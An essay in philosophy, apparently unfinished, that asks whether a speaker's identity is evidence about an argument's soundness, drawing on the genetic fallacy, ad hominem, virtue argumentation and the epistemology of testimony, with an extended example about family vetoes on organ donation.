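# Is a Speaker's Identity Evidence About Whether an Argument Is Sound?

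## Arguments, evidence and speakers

Logic teachers tell students to judge an argument and ignore its author. Yet people learn much of what they know about history, science and politics from what others tell them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out, and nobody trusts every speaker equally. Ignoring the author conflicts with trusting some speakers more than others whenever an argument contains something the listener can't check.

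Suppose that a listener hears the same argument, word for word, from three sources: a bioethicist who has worked on transplantation for years, a lobbyist whose client earns money from transplants, and an AI system that somebody asked for a persuasive case. The argument is that hospitals should stop letting families veto organ donation by people who registered as donors, and one of its premises rests on interviews that the listener cannot see. The source makes no difference to whether the argument is sound, because any flaw in one copy is a flaw in all three. But the listener's confidence that it is sound should depend on the source, because the three are not equally likely to have read the interviews and reported them fairly.

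### Arguments and soundness

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* treats an argument as a collection of things that can be true or false, some of which (the premises) serve as reasons for another (the conclusion). "The clinic closes on Sundays, and today is Sunday, so the clinic is closed" is an argument. Formal logicians often study arguments as objects, apart from the people who produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* also describes a second sense of the word, in which an argument is a speech act in which somebody asserts premises and draws a conclusion from them. The listener in the donation case has heard one argument in the first sense and three in the second, which is part of the answer to the puzzle.

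An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument can still have false premises and a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true, as in "All tigers are mammals, all mammals are animals, so all tigers are animals."

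The same encyclopedia page gives a different tiger argument as an example of a sound one: tigers are mammals, no mammals have scales, so no tigers have scales. The argument is valid, but its second premise is false because pangolins are mammals with scales. It is therefore unsound, even though its conclusion is true. A reader can confirm that an argument is valid, find its premises obvious, and still be wrong about its soundness because they don't know a relevant fact, such as that pangolins have scales.

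### Making true and indicating

Neither definition mentions a speaker. Klement (2002) states in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a valid argument with true premises is sound whatever the class, race, gender or politics of the person who gives it. Whether a listener may treat the speaker's identity as a sign of soundness is a separate question.

A thermometer reading does not make a room warm. The radiator does that. The reading is still a good reason for someone outside the room to believe that it is warm. Evidence, in the sense that matters here, is a fact that should raise or lower a listener's confidence in a claim, whether or not it makes the claim true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidence has a medical example: Koplik spots, which appear in the mouth, are evidence of measles, though they do not give anyone measles. The entry also sets out the definition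 that Bayesians use, who treat degrees of confidence as probabilities. A fact E is evidence for a hypothesis H when

P(H given E) > P(H),

that is, when H is more probable given E than it was without E. How far the probability moves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable E is if H is true divided by how probable E is if H is false.

Whether a speaker's identity counts as evidence also depends on the listener's background knowledge. Someone who has never heard of the link between Koplik spots and measles can see the spots and have no reason to suspect measles. Similarly, learning that a bioethicist gave an argument should raise a listener's confidence in it only if the listener has grounds to think that bioethicists get such matters right more often than other people do. Two listeners can therefore react differently to the same name without either being unreasonable.

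Testimony is someone's say-so, offered or taken as a reason to believe what is said. A listener who believes the pharmacy is shut because a neighbour says so is relying on testimony. If the neighbour adds that it is a public holiday and the pharmacy always shuts on public holidays, the neighbour has given a valid argument, but the listener still has only the neighbour's word for the pharmacy's holiday hours.

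### Four questions in one

"Does it matter who said it?" runs together four questions:

1. Is the argument sound?
2. How confident should the listener be that it is sound?
3. How confident should the listener be in its conclusion?
4. Does the argument deserve the listener's time?

The speaker's identity does not affect whether an argument is sound, unless a premise is about the speaker. Any true premise in the donation argument is still true when a lobbyist reads it out.

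Confidence in soundness is different, because it depends on the listener's evidence. Klement defends some reasoning from origins against the charge of genetic fallacy (the mistake of judging a claim or argument by an irrelevant fact about its origin), and allows that some ways of coming to advance an argument may yield sound arguments more often than unsound ones. In one example, which involves only one person, a mathematician finishes an intricate proof of a surprising theorem, wonders whether it is right, and is reassured by a good record with proofs. The mathematician then remembers writing this proof under great stress, or under pressure to publish, and is reasonably less reassured, even though the proof itself has not changed.

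Confidence in an argument's conclusion can differ from confidence in its soundness because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion, as in the example of the scaleless tigers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a listener thinks it 40% likely that the donation argument is sound, and 50% likely that its conclusion would be true even if the argument were unsound. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, so the listener's confidence in the conclusion should be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the listener then finds a false premise, confidence in soundness drops to zero, but confidence in the conclusion drops only to about 50%, assuming the false premise has no other bearing on the conclusion. The speaker's identity can also affect confidence in the conclusion directly. If a bioethicist believes the conclusion after years of study, their testimony is evidence for it even if the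 written argument is poor.

Declining to read an argument is not a judgment about whether it is sound. A listener may reasonably leave a sound argument unread when it is one of hundreds that arrived that week, and may spend a day on one that is almost certainly unsound because a legislature is about to act on it.

### What "who" includes

A speaker's identity includes their competence and honesty, which bear on an argument in different ways. Competence is knowing the subject well enough to get the premises right, and honesty is sincerely believing what one asserts. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) starts from the fact that speakers sometimes assert falsehoods and sometimes lack sincerity. Checking a speaker's qualifications protects a listener from a sincere amateur's mistakes but not from an expert's deceit.

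Interests are what the source stands to gain or lose. They differ from dishonesty, since even an honest lobbyist may notice the favourable studies first. Courts take interests seriously when they weigh testimony. Audacy's *West Michigan judge stops organ donation process* covers a 2024 case in which the girlfriend of a relative testified that the patient had wanted to keep her organs. The judge gave that testimony more weight because the witness was legally distant from the patient, and stopped the donation.

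Group membership matters mainly because of the experience that comes with it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* describes standpoint epistemology, the view that socially marginalized people who engage in political activism are especially likely to learn about the conditions of their own marginalization, and that their testimony on that subject is therefore valuable. Similarly, someone whose family a hospital once overruled knows something about the distress this causes that a bioethicist may not, but this advantage does not extend to unrelated subjects such as the law of wills.

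The remaining part is how the source produced the argument. A researcher may have followed the data and been ready to publish the opposite result. A lobbyist usually starts with the conclusion and then looks for premises, and an AI system may write a fluent case for whichever side the user requests. Method can matter even when the source is otherwise reliable. A competent, honest debater with nothing at stake who was assigned a side by coin toss would have produced a good-looking argument either way, so the argument's existence is very little evidence about which side is right.

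### The donation argument in full

Family vetoes are common. Albertsen (2020), in *Against the family veto in organ procurement*, cites an international survey in which 25 of 29 countries with opt-in systems required the family's consent before acting on a registered donor's wish. In England, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, staff still ask the family whether a registered decision has changed, and relatives can easily override it. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), which runs the UK's donor register, counted 167 families who overruled a relative's registered or expressed decision to donate in 2025/26. Almost 90% of families supported donation when they knew their relative had made their wishes clear. The bioethicist in the puzzle is also realistic. Shaw (2012), writing as a university lecturer in ethics, argued against the veto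 in *We should not let families stop organ donation from their dead relatives*.

The version that the listener hears runs as follows.

- **Premise 1.** A registered adult's wish about their own body binds others unless a stronger claim opposes it.
- **Premise 2.** Families' distress at being overruled is not such a claim, because it is mild and brief.
- **Premise 3.** The register records what people really wanted.
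- **Premise 4.** No other weighty claim opposes the wish.
- **Conclusion.** Hospitals should stop letting families veto organ donation by registered donors.

If "binds" means that hospitals should carry out the wish and let nobody block it, the argument is valid. Premise 3 establishes a real wish, Premises 2 and 4 rule out everything that might outweigh it, and the conclusion then follows from Premise 1. A lay listener can check this on paper. It is harder to check whether the premises are true, and some are harder to check than others.

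Premise 1 is a moral principle supported by a comparison. Relatives may not cancel a bequest because it upsets them, so they should not cancel a donation either. The listener can test this by thinking about it. Albertsen makes a related point, that even if organs were property that relatives inherit, people can normally direct their property by will. But he takes a serious objection from the philosopher Zambrano: registering as a donor is a form of consent, and consent permits without obliging. If I lend you my car for any purpose and you leave it parked while a sick person needs a lift to hospital, you may have done something terrible, but you have not violated my autonomy. Albertsen replies that this gives no reason to hand the decision to the family in particular, since a coin toss would respect the donor's autonomy just as well. That is a good reply to defenders of the veto, but it does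 not rescue Premise 1, which is true only if the donor's wish is binding. A listener can follow this whole exchange without knowing any facts about hospitals.

The listener can judge whether mild, brief distress should give way to a dead person's wish, which is one part of premise 2, but not whether the distress is in fact mild and brief, because the evidence for that comes from interviews the listener cannot see. Published interviews do not settle the question either. *Decision making on organ donation* (de Groot, van Hoek and colleagues, 2015) analysed 22 interviews with relatives who had been involved in a donation decision, which is a different experience from being overruled. In *Request for organ donation without donor registration*, another Dutch study, half of the relatives who had refused said afterwards that donation could have been an option, but their dead relatives had never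 registered. Albertsen cites American research in which laws giving priority to the donor's own authorization increased families' satisfaction with the outcome. This research is more relevant, but satisfaction does not measure how long distress lasts. Albertsen's own argument does not require the distress to be mild, because it weighs the family's distress against that of patients on the waiting list, three or four of whom, on average, wait longer or miss out with each veto.

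Premise 3 is empirical, and a listener can partly check it against official figures. Albertsen reports that in 9.6% of UK cases where families overruled, they offered new evidence that the person had decided against donating, while 46.5% of cases were genuine overrules. So most of these families were not claiming that the register was wrong. But when a family does claim this, even the people at the bedside may be unable to tell whether it is true. In *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation system in Wales*, a specialist nurse recalled a family who reported that their mother had recently changed her mind, about ten years after she had joined the register. Nurses in the study worried that relatives were using such reports to override earlier decisions, and one asked how anybody could argue with a conversation said to have happened that week.

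Premise 4, the claim of completeness, is the hardest to check because it concerns what the speaker has left out. *Family over rules* (Shaw and colleagues, 2017) lists several considerations that the premise would have to exclude, including stress on staff, the need for families to cooperate if donation is to happen at all, and the danger that overruling them would weaken trust in the system. Albertsen adds the view that a family's bond with the dead person gives it a lasting claim on the body, and the fear that abolishing the veto would reduce the supply of organs. Albertsen finds this fear poorly supported. In a UK survey of 2,072 adults, only 11% thought that their next of kin should be able to overrule their decision to donate, and in Wales the number of available organs dipped slightly after a law limited families' influence, then rose above its earlier level. But Albertsen admits that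 the evidence is sparse, and the Welsh figures cannot isolate the effect of the veto because the same law introduced presumed consent. A lay listener can weigh the considerations that the speaker mentions and any others that come to mind, but depends on the speaker to have looked for the rest and to have been willing to mention them.

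## The genetic fallacy and the case for judging content alone

A listener who trusts the bioethicist's donation argument more than the lobbyist's identical one seems to be committing the genetic fallacy, which logic textbooks warn against. The warning contains a truth about soundness, but it began as a narrower point about the history of science, and teachers have since applied it much more broadly.

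### How the fallacy got its name

Klement dates the term "genetic fallacy" to the 1920s or 1930s, when it meant confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave an early account in *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934). According to the biographical article *Nagel, Ernest*, it was probably the most influential American textbook on its subject in the first half of the twentieth century. Cohen and Nagel considered it a mistake to suppose that the actual history of a science, an art or a social institution "can take the place of a logical analysis" (quoted in Ward 2010, *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*).

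Four years later the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a distinction that later textbooks relied on. How a physicist comes upon a theorem belongs to the context of discovery, which psychologists and historians study. How the physicist then presents it to the public, to show how the facts support it, belongs to the context of justification. The chemist Kekulé, for instance, claimed to have found benzene's ring structure in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. As The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out, the dream is no evidence for or against the ring, which chemists still had to test. The distinction also had a political use. Ward reports the philosopher Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach partly meant to deny that a scientist's being Jewish had any bearing on the validity of a hypothesis, and so to leave no room for a division between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science.

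Later authors widened the fallacy to cover beliefs and arguments in general. In Ward's collection of definitions, Wesley Salmon still ties it to Reichenbach's two contexts, but Abraham Kaplan describes it as judging the truth of an assertion by its source rather than by the evidence or argument for it. Klement found that some textbooks include any verdict based on origins, favorable or unfavorable, while others include only rejections. Morris Engel's textbook defines the fallacy as trying to prove a conclusion false by condemning its source, but its explanation that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability would also rule out praising the source.

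Kaplan's wording makes judging by the source a mistake only when there is evidence or argument *available* to judge by instead. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, a post by the philosopher Maarten Boudry on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of Nazi Germany's research on smoking. German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler, who intensely disliked smoking, gave his own money to an institute for research on the dangers of tobacco. When other Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry drew attention to the Nazi precedent. This was a bad argument because by then there was overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Boudry concludes that the origin of a belief is irrelevant only for someone who has a rock-solid independent justification for it.

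A foreign doctor who read the German papers when they were new, and had nothing else to go on, had good reason to care that a dictator wanted a particular answer and was helping to pay for the research. That fact became almost worthless as evidence once other researchers had confirmed the result.

*Inhaling Democracy* (Elliot, 2015) describes how West German health authorities in the late 1960s and early 1970s, worried about the country's authoritarian past, looked for ways to address smoking that emphasised choice. Nazi history may well be relevant to how hard a state should press its citizens to live healthily, but it is not relevant to whether cigarettes cause cancer.

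### The content-only argument

In its strictest form, the case for ignoring the speaker runs as follows.

1. An argument is sound if and only if it is valid and all its premises are true.
2. Neither its validity nor the truth of its premises depends on who gives it.
3. So who gives it is irrelevant to whether it is sound.
4. So who gives it is no evidence about whether it is sound.

Line 1 is a definition, and the only objection to it is that many everyday arguments do not aim at validity. Bowell and Kingsbury (2013), in *Virtue and Argument*, give the example of an argument that Tom is not fluent in German because he is a New Zealander and only 2% of New Zealanders are. This is good reasoning until the listener learns that Tom is New Zealand's ambassador to Germany. A listener who knows nothing else about Tom therefore has reason to ask whether the speaker is the sort of person who would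 hide such a fact. But the argument fits line 1 if we add the unstated premise that nothing unusual about Tom bears on whether he speaks German. The speaker's character then affects whether to believe that premise, but not the argument's structure. The donation argument already includes such a premise explicitly, since Premise 4 is that no other weighty claim opposes the donor's wish.

Line 2 has a few exceptions. Klement mentions beliefs that are about themselves. If a blow to the head causes someone to believe that all beliefs come from perception, the belief's own history makes it false. Other exceptions are premises about the people giving the argument. "Nobody who profits from transplants is arguing against the family veto" may be true while only the bioethicist is speaking, but it is false once the lobbyist joins in. "I have no financial interest in this" can be true from the bioethicist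 and false from the lobbyist, but the two speakers are then making different claims in the same words. None of the four donation premises is like this, so line 2 holds for the donation argument, as it does for most others.

The mistake comes between lines 3 and 4, where "irrelevant" shifts from meaning "does not make an argument sound" to meaning "does not indicate that an argument is sound." Even in arithmetic, something can indicate that a claim is true without making it true. Whether 8,191 is prime depends only on which numbers divide it, but someone who finds it in a published table of primes has an excellent reason to believe it is prime, because people who compile such tables rarely get them wrong.

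Who makes an argument can be evidence about whether it is sound. Suppose a bioethicist and a lobbyist have each published 100 arguments, and 60 of the bioethicist's are sound but only 30 of the lobbyist's. A listener who picks one at random and cannot check its premises should be 60% confident in it if the bioethicist wrote it and 30% confident if the lobbyist did. *The Genetic Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, makes the same point with the chess computer Deep Blue. People who cannot search the tree of possible moves themselves trust the computer's advice because they understand the code that does the searching. It is hard to see what could determine a belief's reliability other than its causes.

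A defender of the content-only view might answer that the listener is confusing arguments with testimony. According to The Fallacy Files, facts about a person may matter when the person is testifying, but not when the person is arguing. But people usually do both at once. As Bowell and Kingsbury observe, someone who presents an argument is generally asserting its premises, and a listener who accepts a premise purely because the speaker asserted it should care whether the speaker is truthful. The Fallacy Files itself allows that the origin of a premise can be relevant, and rules out appeals to origin only when judging the reasoning that connects the premises to the conclusion.

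Even that narrower ban is too strong for a listener who cannot follow the reasoning. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to reveal that it is not there. The contestant should now switch to the remaining door, which doubles the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Bowell and Kingsbury imagine someone who more or less understands the explanation but has lost hold of it ten minutes later. If reliable experts tell this person that the argument is watertight, it is reasonable to believe them. The experts' word does nothing to make the argument valid, but it is evidence that it is. (Whether their word still adds anything for a listener who *can* follow every step is a harder question.)

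The distinction between discovery and justification still leaves one reasonable demand in place, that something other than a belief's history must establish that the history is relevant to the belief's standing. As Ward explains it, people who keep the two contexts apart can accept that the history is relevant if this demand is met. Compilers' past accuracy gives us reason to trust a table of primes, but nothing similar gives us reason to trust a dream about snakes as a guide to the structure of molecules.

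### Good reasoning from origins

Klement sets out eight non-fallacious patterns of reasoning from origins. In the table, S is a person and p is one of S's beliefs.

| What the listener has found out | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| The fact that makes p true helped to cause S's belief | p is true |
| A highly reliable process produced S's belief | p is probably true |
| A fact that makes p false helped to cause S's belief | p is false |
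| A process that is usually wrong produced S's belief | p is probably false |
| Some other fact, which makes p likely, helped to cause S's belief | p is probably true |
| The best explanation of S's belief is that the fact that makes p true helped to cause it | p is probably true |
| The best explanation of S's belief is that a highly reliable process produced it | p is probably true |
| Somebody argued for p from the best explanation of S's belief, but a better explanation exists | That argument for p is unsound |

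The pattern at the top is valid but of little use. Anyone who knows that the cat's being on the mat caused S to believe that the cat is on the mat already knows where the cat is. It is more useful to know that S saw the cat from a few feet away in broad daylight, because people are nearly always right about such things.

Usually, though, nobody knows exactly where a belief came from, so Klement is most interested in the patterns that begin from the best explanation. Suppose that somebody before 2004 is sure that the next Summer Olympics will be in Athens but cannot remember learning it. They know they don't guess about such things, so the best explanation of their confidence is that they learned it from a newspaper or some other reliable source. They are therefore probably right. A listener can reason about the bioethicist in the same way. The bioethicist's belief that families' distress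 is brief supports Premise 2 if the best explanation for the belief is that the interviews show it, but much less if the best explanation is that everyone in the bioethicist's department thinks so.

This kind of reasoning is open to a reply that looks like a textbook genetic fallacy. Suppose somebody defends Premise 1 by arguing that nearly everyone feels bound by the wishes of the dead, and that the best explanation is that such wishes are binding. A critic may answer that people feel this way because they grew up with inheritance law. Klement defends such replies because the original argument was itself about where a belief came from. If the critic's explanation is better, the argument fails. Premise 1 may still be true, but its defender needs another reason for it.

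### Why a bad origin seldom disproves anything

A reliable process gives a listener reason to think that the belief it produces is true, but an unreliable one does not normally give a reason to think that the belief is false. Klement's example is the Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is right half the time. If a listener discovers that someone formed a belief by consulting one, that person's belief is no longer a reason to accept the claim, but the claim is still as likely to be true as it was before the person had a view.

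To disprove p, the listener needs what Klement calls an anti-reliable process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Such processes are rare, but Klement suggests two examples: teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions. (Vague predictions are merely unreliable, because they can come true in so many ways.) *Attacking Character* (Battaly, 2010) adapts another example from the philosopher Edward Craig. An eyewitness who regularly mistakes red for green, and green for red, reports a red car leaving the scene of a crime. A listener who knows about the mix-up can work out that the car was green.

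This asymmetry helps reconcile two examples that seem to conflict. Boudry imagines a friend who says that the CIA is tapping his phone. Once you learn that the friend has persecutory delusions, you stop taking the claim seriously, and it would be silly to call that a fallacy. Ward imagines a man with paranoid schizophrenia who says that someone is closely monitoring him all day, and argues that his illness does not show that he is wrong. It may even make the claim more likely, because people who worry about him may be keeping watch. Both are right, because the diagnosis only removes the support that the man's word gave the claim, and the listener goes back to how likely the claim was without it. The CIA is very unlikely to be tapping a given person's phone, but it is not so unlikely that relatives are watching over someone who is seriously ill.

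A critic can always turn an attack on origins into a valid argument by adding a premise, but the new premise is usually false. Ward imagines a man, Jason, who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because of a childhood head injury. To conclude that Jason is wrong, the critic has to add that every belief with such a cause is false. Jason's belief is a counterexample, since the cube root of 27 is 3.

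So a listener who discovers that the donation argument comes from a lobbyist loses a reason to believe that families' distress is mild and brief, without gaining a reason to believe that it is severe and lasting. The discovery would support the opposite conclusion only if lobbyists were wrong about such things more often than chance. But when true and false claims would serve the client equally well, a lobbyist has good reason to use the true ones.

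### Three ways of attacking the arguer

An ad hominem is now understood as a reply that attacks the arguer instead of the argument, but the term once named a respectable way of arguing. Locke in 1689, and logicians before him, used it for drawing consequences from what an opponent had already conceded. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock traces how the phrase came to mean a personal attack. He finds the change complete in an 1882 textbook by Jevons, whose examples include the advice to a barrister: "No case; abuse the plaintiff's attorney". Textbooks now divide personal attacks into three kinds.

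In an *abusive* ad hominem, the arguer alleges that the speaker has a fault of character or intellect. This is relevant when the listener is relying on the speaker's word and the fault makes that word less reliable. In 1970 a Canadian member of parliament, Hees, told the House of Commons that a government plane could cross the Atlantic with the proper stops, and that he knew this because he had bought the plane. Prime Minister Trudeau replied with an irrelevant joke insinuating that Hees was a drunk. Hitchcock is less critical of a letter that a fur industry official wrote to a newspaper when the actress Brigitte Bardot was campaigning against Canada's seal hunt. The letter listed Bardot's convictions for inciting hatred but gave readers no information about seals. Media reports attributed no arguments to Bardot, only an appeal that drew attention because it came from her, so Hitchcock thinks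 it fair to question her standing.

The *circumstantial* ad hominem alleges an interest or a bias. At a public talk in 2005, Howard Barker, a Canadian government scientist, claimed on a slide that the people behind almost all criticisms of climate predictions had much to lose from a change in policy. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such allegations are typically a warning to scrutinize the other side's arguments very carefully, and Barker agreed that this was the point. Used this way, the allegation is reasonable. In the donation case, it gives the listener a reason to look up the lobbyist's interviews, but not to assume what they say before checking.

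The *tu quoque* ("you too") is the charge that critics do what they condemn. In an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, a sportsman accused of barbarity for killing hares asks his accusers why they eat meat. His question doesn't show that there is nothing wrong with hunting, but it does put the accusers under some pressure to explain why killing for food is different from killing for sport. Similarly, if the bioethicist had once overruled a parent's registered wish to donate, the donation argument would be just as sound. But it would be fair to ask what the bioethicist felt at the time, and the answer might bear on Premise 2.

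Hitchcock concludes that there is no ad hominem fallacy. He borrows the logician Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that occurs fairly often and tends to deceive people. He argues that real personal attacks either make a legitimate point or are diversions that involve no reasoning. This seems too generous. Hitchcock discusses only a handful of cases, and the tobacco industry's use of the Nazis looks like a real attempt to get people to reject a policy because of who had once favoured it. But he is right that one should look at what conclusion an attacker draws before calling the attack a fallacy.

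### Does character belong in appraising arguments?

Some philosophers give the arguer's character a larger role. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual virtues, such as good eyesight, reliable memory or open-mindedness. Andrew Aberdein's *Virtue in Argument* (2010) proposed a similar approach to arguments. Bowell and Kingsbury read it as implying that a good argument depends partly on the arguer exercising their virtues well.

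Battaly makes a more modest claim. She thinks it legitimate to attack a speaker for an unreliable faculty, such as poor colour vision, for a settled intellectual vice, such as dogmatism, or for failing on a particular occasion to do what an intellectually virtuous person would do. For example, a doctor who diagnoses a bacterial infection while ignoring negative tests and colleagues' objections does not know that the patient has an infection, and so cannot pass on that knowledge. Moral faults matter less. The television doctor Gregory House is cruel, but his diagnoses are nearly always right, so patients should believe them. Battaly holds that any such attack can establish only that listeners should not believe the speaker *solely* on the speaker's say-so. She considers it illegitimate to conclude that the claim is false or the argument invalid, or to dismiss either of them unheard.

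Bowell and Kingsbury accept nearly all of this, but they object to the further idea that an arguer's virtues could make an argument good. Someone might recite a valid argument with true premises without understanding it, or while mistakenly thinking that its premises are false. The argument is still good, even though the person has put it forward by accident. Knowledge is different, because someone who arrives at a true belief by accident does not have knowledge. If character helped to make arguments good, two people who presented the same premises for the same conclusion would be giving different arguments, and nobody could repeat someone else's good argument and be confident that it was still good.

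Aberdein (2014), in *In Defence of Virtue*, replies that the charge of ad hominem against virtue theories depends on an ambiguity in the definition of "ad hominem". Paglieri (2015), in *Bogency and Goodacies*, thinks that Bowell and Kingsbury's criticism is misdirected. Aberdein (2023) maintains that virtues are enough to evaluate arguments. McKeon (2024), in *On the Virtue-theoretic Approach to Argument Appraisal*, sets out the criticisms that an argument's strength is conceptually independent of the arguer's traits and that virtue theorists can study arguing without a virtue-based account of appraisal.

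Bowell and Kingsbury are plainly right that a speaker's identity does not affect whether an argument is sound. An argument about tigers does not become unsound because a fool recites it. A virtue theorist can reply that people argue well or badly, but that describes the act of arguing, not the premises and conclusion. The listener in the donation case does not need to settle this dispute, because Battaly agrees with Bowell and Kingsbury that a speaker's character can be a reason to believe or doubt a premise the listener has to take on trust.

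### What a refutation has to do

The content-only view is right that an answer in a debate must address the argument's content, though it is wrong that listeners must ignore the speaker's identity when deciding what to believe. Suppose an opponent of the donation argument says that the lobbyist's client makes money from transplants. The audience should now trust Premise 2 less. But the opponent has not said which premise is false or which step does not follow, and could have made the same remark about every argument the lobbyist has given for the client, including the sound ones. If the bioethicist gives the same argument the next day, the objection no longer applies, even though the argument still has any false premise it had before.

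Bowell and Kingsbury make the same point about the head of a brewing company who argues against raising the drinking age. The brewer has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but pointing that out does not answer the brewer's argument. On the modest use of origins that Ward defends, the lobbyist's opponent can fairly say that the audience has no good reason yet to accept a particular premise, and ask for one. The lobbyist then has to produce the interviews. To show that Premise 2 is false, the opponent would need to find families whom hospitals overruled and ask them how long the distress lasted.

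## What a listener takes on trust when hearing an argument

Until the lobbyist produces the interviews, anyone who accepts Premise 2 is taking the lobbyist's word for it. This is a difficulty for the content-only view, because people usually give arguments so that others won't have to take their word.

### Telling and arguing

In *What Is It to Believe Someone?* (1979), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that philosophy teachers hope their pupils will come to see that what the teachers say is true, if it is, rather than believe them. A pupil who accepts Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number only because the teacher is honest has a true belief but does not understand why it is true.

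Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that a speaker who simply tells someone something openly takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a reason to believe it. If a neighbour tells you that the shop is open late and you find it shut, you can complain to the neighbour. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, similarly distinguishes changing the evidence available to a listener from inviting the listener's trust. In one of Hinchman's examples, a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he does not treat this as a reason to believe it. She is entitled to feel slighted, unless he doubts her watch rather than her. A mathematics teacher has no such reason to feel slighted when a pupil refuses to accept a step before seeing why it follows.

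Arguing seems to be a different activity from telling. Schmitt's *The Assurance View of Testimony* notes that Moran lists argument and demonstration among the activities in which people assert things without assuring anyone of them. A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions a persuasive lawyer who has a great argument for a claim without believing it. If jurors can see for themselves that the argument is good, it does not matter who gave it or whether that person believes the claim.

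But the listener in the donation case cannot look at the interviews, so they receive premise 2 as testimony, even if the speaker only meant to argue.

Moran holds that a speaker's assurance is a different kind of reason from evidence. On Schmitt's reading, Moran accepts that an assurance gives a *good* reason to believe something only under certain background conditions, such as the speaker being sincere and having taken proper care in forming the belief. A listener who accepts Moran's theory therefore still needs to care what sort of person is speaking. Schmitt uses these conditions to criticise Moran's comparison of assuring with promising. You can hold me to a promise to weed the garden even if I was irresponsible to make it, but if I irresponsibly assure you that it rained in Portland, I have given you no good reason to believe that it did. The disagreement over whether an assurance is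 evidence is partly verbal. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, many philosophers use "evidence" for any reason to believe something, and in that sense an assurance is evidence too.

### Testimony inside the donation argument

The donation argument depends on the speaker's word in at least four ways. Most obviously, the listener has to trust the reported facts, namely that the interviews took place and that the families said what the speaker reports.

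The listener may also be unable to follow the reasoning that leads from those facts to the premise. Suppose, for illustration, that the bioethicist wrote to 80 families whom hospitals had overruled, that 30 agreed to an interview, and that 24 of those 30, or 80%, described distress that faded within a few months. But if the 50 who did not reply were all still too upset to talk, the true figure is 24 out of 80, or 30%. A statistician can sometimes estimate how much the families who did not reply differ from those who did, for instance by comparing early replies with late ones. A lay listener who reads that the bioethicist "corrected for non-response" has to trust that the correction was sensible.

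The listener also takes on trust judgements drawn from experience. A transcript can't show that a family's distress was mild. Somebody who has sat with many bereaved people has to decide whether a widow who cries throughout the interview, but says she has made her peace with what happened, is coping well or badly. They may be good at this without being able to state any rule for it. Premise 3 involves similar judgements, since nurses have to decide whether a family that reports a late change of mind is telling the truth.

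Finally, the listener trusts the speaker not to have left out anything important. The speaker gives this assurance explicitly in premise 4, but in most arguments, like the one about Tom the New Zealander, it is only implied.

Speakers rarely mark the claims that a listener takes on trust as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard assertion is unguarded, so it expresses full belief and not just a suspicion. The sentence "Families' distress is mild and brief" reads the same whether the writer read every transcript or half-remembers a conference talk.

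### Does trust need evidence?

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a listener to accept testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the two main positions to David Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume thought that we properly trust reports only because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. His view is a form of *reductionism*, because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. Applied to the neighbour and the shop, the inference that the encyclopedia sets out runs:

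1. My neighbour says that the shop is open late.
2. In the past, my neighbour and similar people have usually been right about such things.
3. So my neighbour is probably right this time.
4. So the shop is open late.

*Non-reductionists* hold that a listener may believe a speaker without first having such evidence, unless there is a particular reason for doubt, much as people trust their eyes. Reid argued that if trust came from experience, it would grow with age, but children are the most trusting people.

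One argument for requiring more evidence to believe what we are told than to believe what we see is that people can lie. Christopher Green replies that a forger can deceive the eye, yet we do not usually think that people need evidence against forgery before they believe what they see. Jennifer Lackey, who rejects reductionism, still thinks that listeners need some positive reason for trust. In her example, an alien drops what looks like a diary in English describing events on its home planet. The finder has no idea whether the words have their English meanings or whether the diary is ironic, so Lackey considers it gullible to believe it. Others don't share her intuition. Few philosophers today accept Hume's view in full, and some of the remaining dispute may be about labels. For example, Elizabeth Fricker argues that listeners have a duty to watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy,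 but Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson argue that a non-reductionist can accept this too.

The two positions give similar advice about the donation argument. The bioethicist's years of work give a reductionist the positive evidence they ask for, and the lobbyist's client gives a non-reductionist a reason for withdrawing trust. The positions differ most over a speaker the listener knows nothing about, such as whoever wrote an unsigned leaflet. A reductionist wants some reason to think that people who write such leaflets report interviews accurately, while a non-reductionist lets the listener believe the leaflet until something counts against it. But most adults know that people who hand out political leaflets tend to favor one side, and that already counts against the leaflet. So the speaker's identity matters on both views for an adult with ordinary background knowledge.

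### Experts rely on testimony too

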